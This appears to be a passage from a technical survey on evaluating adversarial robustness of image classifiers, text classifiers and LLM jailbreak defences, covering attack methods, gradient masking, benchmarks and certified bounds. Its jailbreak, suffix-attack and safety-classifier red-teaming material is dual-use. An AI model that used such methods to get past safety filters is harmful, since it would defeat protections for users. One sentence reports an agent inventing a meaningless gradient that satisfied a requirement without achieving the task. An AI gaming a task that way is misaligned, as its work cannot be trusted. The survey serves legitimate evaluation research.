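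A less obvious fault is in the loss. With some losses, such as the averaged loss on randomised ensembles, even a perfect search for the maximum returns a point that does not defeat the defence. For example, a defence might classify images and also reject suspicious ones. The attacker then needs both a wrong label and acceptance, and each has a score that is positive when the attacker achieves it. One candidate image scores 3.0 for the label and −0.5 for acceptance, and another scores 0.5 for both. An attacker who maximises the sum picks the first image, with 2.5 against 1.0, and the defence rejects it. Maximising the smaller of the two scores picks the second, which is misclassified and accepted.

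Tramèr and colleagues often got past detectors without any such balancing. They took an ordinary image from another class and altered the original until the network's internal features for the two images matched. A detector that accepts the ordinary image will then tend to accept the altered one.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask its gradients. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changes which values are kept and makes the output jump. RobustBench's two figures are furthest apart for this network.

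### The anti-adversary layer

Some later defences run their own optimisation each time they classify an input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them and found that all nine papers had overstated robust accuracy, by 5 to 52 percentage points. Five of the defences were built on networks that were already robust. None of these improved robust accuracy, and four slightly lowered it. The remaining four defences started from networks with little or no robustness; three gained 4 to 6 points and one gained 34. Classification took between 2 and 518 times as long.

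The same study found a fault in an earlier test of the stable neural ODE, another RobustBench entry with a large gap. The designers had used AutoAttack to make adversarial examples on the underlying network, then tried them on the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it failed on more than half of the images, so most of the images in the test were unaltered. Accuracy was 60.9% under this test and 52.2% when every image was perturbed.

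The anti-adversary layer is the most instructive of the nine, because its own paper, *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, distinguishes between attackers who know about the layer and attackers who don't. The layer works in three steps:

1. Run the base classifier on the input and note its label.
2. Take two signed gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in that label.
3. Classify the altered input and return the result.

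Each step moves a pixel value by 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. The layer can therefore move a pixel almost ten times as far as the attacker, whose limit is 8/255. These are the paper's results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates gradients from scores | 80.1% | 86.9% |
| Square Attack | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| AutoAttack | 60.53% | 79.21% |

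For an undefended CIFAR-10 network the gain was enormous. Accuracy after 10,000 NES queries rose from 4.8% to 72.7%.

The paper did not test an attacker who knows about the layer, but it points out that such an attacker could ignore the layer and attack the base classifier. If the base classifier gives a wrong label, the layer makes it more confident in that label, so the attack still works. Since anything that fools the base classifier therefore also fools the defended one, the base classifier's robust accuracy is an upper bound on the defended classifier's, not a lower bound as the paper concludes. It is also approximately a lower bound, because the layer changes almost no correct labels, as its negligible effect on ordinary accuracy shows. The two classifiers should therefore have nearly the same true robust accuracy, and the 19-point gain under AutoAttack is an overestimate.

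Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, an attack that looks only at labels. It left 66.6% accuracy with the layer and 66.6% without. That is what one would expect, since the layer changes the scores and gradients but hardly ever the label, and a label-only attacker sees practically the same classifier in both cases. (AutoAttack's 60.53% is lower, presumably because a label-only attack is weaker on a plain network.)

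The layer's designers suggest using robustness to query attacks to choose between classifiers with equal worst-case figures. That would be reasonable if the layer protected against query attacks in general, but RayS is a query attack that works against it without any knowledge of the layer.

### The multi-scale ensemble

A closely watched recent case is the defence proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). It makes copies of the image at four resolutions, adds noise and small random shifts to each, and stacks the copies into one input. It then takes predictions from many layers of the network instead of only the last, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the middle layers still predicting dog.

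A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. In the released code, a class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers. No single layer can dominate the result, and the layer that determines a class's score keeps changing as the attacker alters the image.

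Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, which would have been records on both datasets. They also argued that their network was robust because attacks on it produced changes that people could interpret, such as recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on earlier robust networks had.

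Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, run on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
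| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a version of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while searching for adversarial examples. Examples found by attacking this simplified copy fooled the real defence more often than examples found by attacking the real defence directly, which is a clear case of gradient masking. The figures come from only 100 test images, but the sampling error of about 6 points either way is far too small to explain the gap between them and the original claim.

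The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the 8/255 limit in each round was measured from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. An attack that stays inside the perturbation set can only overestimate robust accuracy, but this one left the set, so its result could be an underestimate. Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction, and the table above comes from their repaired attack. They now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program, which takes little effort and would have caught the mistake.

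Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers. This is a different network from the one that scored 13.6%, so the two results don't conflict. The new figure is still less than half of the 48% first reported.

Fort also objects to the perturbation set. A lecture audience, shown two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes, agreed with the network's "wrong" answers, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a perturbation of 8/255 is enough to change what people see in such small pictures, some of these adversarial examples aren't really errors. This is a fair objection to the choice of ε, but two selected images aren't enough to tell how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial examples were interpretable and others were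 not. In any case, interpretable changes turned out to be poor evidence of robustness.

### Signs of a failing attack

A tester can often discover that an attack is failing without knowing the right answer, because certain results are impossible if the search is any good. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats one with many steps. More steps shouldn't help the defence, since the attacker can always keep the best point found so far.
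- An attack without gradients beats one with them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, say with 100,000 points per image.
- Raising ε doesn't make the attack more successful. The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero.

The last of these is easy to check on images. On a 0-to-1 scale, ε = 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all of these the same label, which is right for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. At ε = 1 the attacker can submit any picture. A measured accuracy of 40% at either value would therefore mean that the attack is broken.

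These signs were sometimes visible in the original papers. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack and 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by Nicholas Carlini, describes an even plainer case involving a defence published at a leading security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images, and the defence paper's own attack raised this to 100% on the images tested. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

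Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. On the one-input classifier from the section on gradient attacks, for example, a gradient attack that starts from the original input with ε = 0.1 misses the adversarial example on the far side of the hump. It still passes the tests for a larger limit and an unlimited budget, because it reaches a different error at ε = 0.2, and extra steps never make it do worse. Random sampling would expose the problem in this case, because about 16% of the permitted range is adversarial, but in thousands of dimensions that share could be far too small for sampling to find an adversarial example.

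### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem whose answer the tester already knows. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed one in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), now usually called the binarization test. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the tester:

1. Keeps the defended network but replaces its final layer with a new one that has only two classes.
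2. Trains the new layer so that each test input belongs to one class while some point in its perturbation set belongs to the other. That point is the planted adversarial example.
3. Adjusts the new layer so that random search doesn't find such points too easily.
4. Runs the original attack, unchanged, and counts how often it finds an adversarial example.

In the test, every input has an adversarial example by construction, so any failure to find one is due to the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of the defences, while the stronger attacks that had broken those eleven passed.

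On the multi-scale ensemble, the original evaluation found the planted examples for just 60% of inputs. This was enough to show that the 62% and 48% figures were unreliable before anyone had built a better attack, but not how unreliable they were. Against the real CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 27 points and the best attack lowered it by 78, so AutoAttack found only about a third of the errors now known to exist. The planted examples were evidently easier to find than the real ones.

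A tester can't use the pass rate to correct a robust accuracy figure, and even a perfect pass rate doesn't guarantee that the figure is right. The test also replaces the final layer, so it can miss a fault that comes from that layer, such as logits so large that the gradient rounds to zero. It is best used to reject bad attacks, which it does well.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automated part of the work. It observes that experts mostly recombine familiar parts: a loss, a search method, and some change to the network that makes its gradients usable. Its program searches over combinations of these parts for each defence.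 In tests on 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. It can only combine parts it has been given, so an unfamiliar defence may still need a person, or at least a system that can read the defence's code and write new code in response.

Language-model agents can do both. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 75 implementations of image defences. Research code from public repositories makes up 51 of them, and the other 24 are tidy versions written as exercises for a self-study course. An agent gets the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the limit. A defence counts as broken if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

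The agents work through the same stages as a human attacker: they get the defence running, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and then extend it to many. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running and made 22 differentiable. The single step worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. Most of the losses after the first stage were due to gradient masking. In one case the agent got round a non-differentiable operation by inventing a gradient equal to the sum of the pixel values, which met the requirement for a gradient but gave the attack no useful direction. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have.

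The latest scores come from the version published in July 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025):

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2025) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these scores almost certainly understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. The score on research code had already risen from 21% to 37% within a few months, although part of that gain came from combining several agents.

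The highest possible score is also probably below 100%. The benchmark includes some adversarially trained networks, and if a network labels 88% of ordinary images correctly and has a true robust accuracy of 60%, no attack can push its accuracy below half. An agent may therefore fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is weak, and the benchmark results don't show which. Anyone can verify a success by measuring how far the altered images are from the originals and running the classifier on them. An attack on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in the first version of the benchmark, so designers have little excuse for not trying one before publishing a robustness figure.

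## Text classifiers: word changes, attack compute and human attackers

A text attacker has to swap one symbol for another and cannot change the input gradually, as an image attacker can with pixel values. The perturbation set is a finite list of alternative texts. Sometimes the list is short enough to check in full, which gives an exact search without a solver, but usually it is far too long.

Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words with five options each, counting the original. That makes $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible sentences. A greedy attacker goes through the words once, tries the four alternatives for each, and keeps whichever lowers the correct label's score the most, which takes 40 runs of the classifier. Limiting the number of changes makes exhaustive search much easier. If the attacker may replace at most three of the ten words, there are only 8,441 sentences to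 try.

Greedy search was exact for the linear spam filters in the first section, but it can fail when words interact. Suppose the correct label has a score of 0.4 and the classifier makes an error when that score falls below zero. Replacing one word raises the score to 0.5, replacing another raises it to 0.6, and replacing both lowers it to −0.2. The greedy attacker rejects each replacement on its own, so it never tries both together.

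Gradients help less than they do with images. A network's first layer turns each word or character into a list of numbers, its embedding. For a swap from embedding $e$ to $e'$, the gradient predicts a change in the loss of

$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

A gradient accurately predicts the effect of a tiny change, but swapping a word is a large change, and the prediction can be badly wrong. Attackers therefore use gradients to shortlist swaps and then run the classifier on each one. Even shortlisting this way can make an attack weaker. In one test in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, an attack on a defended language model succeeded on 88.0% of 50 prompts when it ignored gradients and on an average of 42.7% when it used them to pick candidates. The three runs with gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of prompts, so a single run would not have reliably measured that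 version's success rate.

### Edits, and whether they keep the meaning

The usual distance for character changes is the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that a text of $m$ characters has at most $(2m+1)(a+1)$ versions one edit away, where $a$ is the size of the alphabet. The longest news items in their tests had 844 characters. With an alphabet of 100, a text of that length has up to 170,589 versions one edit away. Two edits give up to about 29 billion combinations, many of them duplicates.

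Their attack, Charmer, is greedy and edits one character at a time. It first puts a test character in each position in turn, measures how much the loss changes, and keeps only the most sensitive positions. It then tries every character at those positions and keeps the change that gives the highest loss. If the classifier's label hasn't changed, it repeats the process. If it kept 20 positions, each edit to the 844-character text would take about 3,700 runs of the classifier instead of 170,589.

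On a news classifier built on BERT, an older language model, Charmer flipped 98.5% of labels with an average of 3.7 edits. TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, flipped 79.0% with an average of 53 edits, and BAE-R, another word-replacement attack, flipped 17.1%. A tester who had run only BAE-R would have thought the classifier fairly robust. But the three attacks allow different kinds of changes, so their search methods explain only part of the gap.

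The rules on which changes an attack may make can greatly affect its measured success rate. Some defences run a typo corrector before the classifier, and the original tests of these defences ruled out simple changes such as adding or deleting a space. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that relaxing a single rule could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%. Both figures may be correct for their own perturbation sets, but the first is of little use when real attackers can add or delete spaces.

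Replacing a single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, and no distance measure reliably detects this. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the developers of one word-level attack found that 56.5% of its altered sentences had changed in meaning. If such an attack flips 80% of labels, it has found genuine adversarial examples for only about 35% of the inputs. The tester would report a robust accuracy of 20% when the evidence supports about 65%. The faulty attack on the multi-scale ensemble led to the same kind of error.

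### Greedy search against exhaustive search

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, made their perturbation sets small enough to check completely. For character changes, they let the attacker replace a letter only with a nearby one on the keyboard. Their example sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 variants with up to three typos. This equals the number of ways to change one, two or three of its 26 letters if each letter has one permitted replacement (26 + 325 + 2,600). With five replacements per letter, there would be 333,255 variants.

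They trained small convolutional networks on adversarial examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which symbols to replace. They then tested the networks against HotFlip and against every permitted variant of each input. The exhaustive test gives the true robust accuracy.

| Task and permitted change | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive search | Overestimate (points) |
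|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | 74.9% | 25.8% | 49.1 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 |
| News items, typos | 85.5% | 81.6% | 3.9 |

HotFlip puts the two film-review networks within 2 points of each other, but they are really 49 points apart. The networks were tested with the same attack they had been trained to resist, which probably explains much of the large error. It can't explain all of it, because the other two networks had the same training and the errors in their figures are small. One plausible reason is that a typo usually turns a word into one the network has hardly seen, while a synonym has a similar embedding and does less damage. News items are also longer than single sentences from film reviews, so a few typos destroy less of the evidence. A reader can't tell from the HotFlip column alone which figure is wrong by 49 points and which is wrong by 2.

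When the list is too long to check, a certificate can still give a lower bound. Most earlier certificates for text allowed only replacements, because an insertion or deletion changes the length of the input and the usual interval arithmetic requires a fixed length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead bounds how far one edit of any kind can move the gap between two classes' scores. If the correct class leads by 2.7 and no edit can move the gap by more than 1, no two edits can flip the label. The method takes one run of the classifier per text, but it is still hard to guarantee that even one or two typos won't change the label. On news items the method certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two, and it applies only to convolutional classifiers trained to keep the effect of each edit small.

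### Success keeps rising with compute

For large language models the lists are longer still. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned two families of language models into classifiers: Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. There were six tasks:

- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
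- two tasks that compare chatbot replies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness
- checking whether two passwords match
- checking which of two words is longer

They chose classification largely because it leaves no doubt about whether an attack has worked.

Each of the three attacks used by Howe and colleagues adds a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of the text. The first tries random strings until one works. The second improves its string over many rounds, using gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. The third builds its string one token at a time, keeping several candidates at each step. Howe and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled texts whose label the attack flips. A spam filter with 99% ordinary accuracy and a 50% attack success rate therefore has a measured robust accuracy of 49.5%.

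Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The attacker's compute had a much more regular effect. Success rose smoothly as the attack ran longer, across models, sizes and attacks. Adversarial training lowered the success rate, but it still rose smoothly with more attack compute. For Pythia on spam, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

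The strongest attacks on image classifiers tend to end up within a fraction of a point of each other, but attacks on text classifiers can keep improving with more compute. If the success rate is still rising when the tester stops, the result depends on the tester's budget. The rate must eventually level off because the perturbation set is finite. But ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{47}$ strings, and nobody knows how far the true robust accuracy is below the measured figure.

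A fixed budget can also get the ranking wrong. Take two hypothetical classifiers whose odds of being fooled rise with every tenfold increase in compute, by a factor of 4 for A and 2 for B:

| Attack compute | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's budget | 5% | 10% |
| 10 times as much | 17% | 18% |
| 100 times as much | 46% | 31% |
| 1,000 times as much | 77% | 47% |

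Classifier A looks twice as good as the other classifier at the tester's budget but is clearly worse at a hundred times that budget. If the tester reports attack success at several budgets, readers may be able to predict this reversal. Extending the curve to untested budgets is still a guess, but a better one than assuming that attack success stops rising.

Howe and colleagues warn against concluding that a model is robust because it resists the best current attacks, since future attackers will be able to run attacks for longer. At every model size they studied, an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate on spam while increasing compute more slowly than the defender did. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. This seems possible, but it requires extrapolating well past their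 largest model.

They also tested the attacker's string at other positions in the text. Large models that had trained against strings at the end kept most of their robustness when the string came 90% of the way through, but no model of any size reliably kept it when the string came at the start. A tester who only added strings at the end would not have found this weakness, even with more compute.

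### People as the search method

Some tasks have no formula for the correct label and no natural limit on changes. The attacker may write anything, and a person has to judge whether the classifier got it wrong. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project of this kind at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The goal was for it to never let one through.

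On ordinary text, the classifier was close to that goal before any adversarial training. Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations involved an injury. With the filter set strictly enough to also reject at least a quarter of the harmless ones, the estimated rate fell to 0.003%. The classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations in a test set of about 100,000. Adversarially trained versions missed two or three, so random testing couldn't distinguish the classifiers.

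Contractors could. Their job was to write a passage that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier, and other contractors then checked that the injury was real. Some of them had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. This is greedy search with a person choosing the moves and making sure that the meaning survives. The final version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* gives these average times per successful example, with 95% confidence intervals:

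| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Even after adversarial training, a determined person could make the classifier fail within half an hour, although it failed on only about one in 33,000 ordinary continuations. The two figures measure different things because the contractors could write passages that the language model would almost never produce. The time a person needs to find a failure is the relevant figure for anyone who wants no failures at all. Adversarial training doubled that time, which was a real improvement but far short of the original goal. The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive.

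The paper also corrected its estimate of how much the tool helped. Its first version reported that the tool sped up attacks by a factor of 10, based on an informal trial in which one contractor found an example every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in 3.5 hours without it. A single success in 3.5 hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 40 minutes to several days. The larger experiment in the table gives a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Human attack times vary so much that a tester needs many successes from several people to get a reliable average.

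The measured times also depend on the attackers and their goals. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases. In a sample of their attacks on the final classifier, one of the clearest examples only implied that a character's father had died. When Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they produced passages with direct injuries, partly because they had different ideas about where to look. The contractors' average of 26 minutes therefore reflects one group's habits, and a more skilled attacker might find worse failures in much less time.

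### Language-model defences, bounded from both sides

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies both kinds of bound to defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. Robustness is the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses. The upper bound comes from a white-box attack that adds 20 tokens to each of 50 requests, choosing them by searching against the model and its defence together. On three open models, the attack reduced the robustness of four deterministic defences to 0%, except for one combination of model and defence that kept 2%. Most of these defences had looked far more robust against fixed attacks prepared on the undefended models.

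With so low an upper bound, the deterministic defences need no lower bound. The small sample matters little either: no refusals in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. (The test counts a reply as a refusal if it contains one of a list of stock phrases, which is a crude measure.)

Defences that randomly alter the input kept 62% to 88% under the same attack. These figures are loose upper bounds, because randomness interferes with the attack's search, as it did in the image defences. Twenty added tokens are also enough to make a harmful request look harmless, so the true figures are probably much lower.

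For the lower bound, the paper studies a detector that flags harmful requests and certifies how many tokens an attacker can change without escaping it. The simplest version hides each token with probability β before the detector sees the request. Let $g(x)$ be the share of such randomised copies that the detector flags. If the attacker changes $d$ tokens, all of them are hidden at once with probability $\beta^d$, and the detector then sees nothing of the attack. It follows that

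$$g(x_{\text{adv}})\ge g(x)-(1-\beta^d)$$

If the detector flags every copy of the original request, it still flags at least a share $\beta^d$ of the copies after $d$ tokens are changed. The system raises the alarm when the flagged share exceeds 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. The guarantee therefore holds for up to 4 changed tokens with $\beta = 0.1$ and up to 7 with $\beta = 0.25$.

The measured averages are lower because the detector doesn't flag every copy. A closely related version replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them. With GPT-4o as the detector and β = 0.1, its certificates cover an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. With Llama-3-8B and β = 0.25, they cover an average of 6.41 substitutions in the text after a fixed opening.

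These guarantees depend on the extremely low alarm threshold. Raising it to 0.1 cuts the average certified number of tokens to zero in the configurations tested. Applying the low threshold reliably would take tens of thousands of runs per request, which few operators would pay for.

The two bounds are also too far apart to determine the true robustness. The attack adds 20 tokens, while the certificates cover only about six substitutions. For a randomised defence facing 20 added tokens, the true robustness could therefore be anywhere from zero up to the value measured under the attack, which ranges from 62% to 88%.

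A better certificate couldn't add much to the 2.02 tokens already certified for short requests when the attacker may change any token. The researchers marked the words that make each request harmful and estimated that, on average, a request stays harmful under any change of up to 2.12 tokens. Beyond that, an attacker can delete the harmful part, and a detector that stops flagging the request is then correct.

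### Results that are harder to define and compare

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move from image classifiers to chatbots has made research on attacks less rigorous. A jailbreaker may usually write anything, and success depends on someone's opinion of whether the reply is harmful. Automated attacks on image classifiers long ago became better than people at finding the worst case, but as of 2025 people were still better at attacking chatbots. A worst-case attack on a chatbot is hard even to define, because there is no agreed set of inputs to search.

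Testers often use another language model to judge the replies, and this creates errors in both directions. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, which exaggerates the attack's success. An attack that works on the chatbot can also cause the judge to miss the harmful reply, so the attack is recorded as a failure. A defence could even guarantee itself a perfect score by using the test's own judge to block replies.

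Rando and colleagues mention the counterargument that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than image classification, because the defender only has to prevent one kind of behaviour whatever the context, while an image classifier has to get every class right. They advise researchers who want scientific understanding to study narrower problems with formal definitions. Typos within a fixed edit distance are one example, and researchers can establish facts like the 49-point error in the film-review test only by studying such problems.

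Even with an agreed goal, success rates are hard to compare. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) notes that many evaluations use between 40 and 159 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so two defences tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Attack budgets also vary. One common attack uses 256,000 forward passes per request by default and another uses about 60,000, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

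Small choices in the setup can change an attack's measured success rate as much as a defence does. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with several reasonable versions of the formatting, token filter and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text, lowered it to 47%. If one paper reports 47% for a defended model and another reports 85% for an undefended one, the difference could come entirely from the setup.
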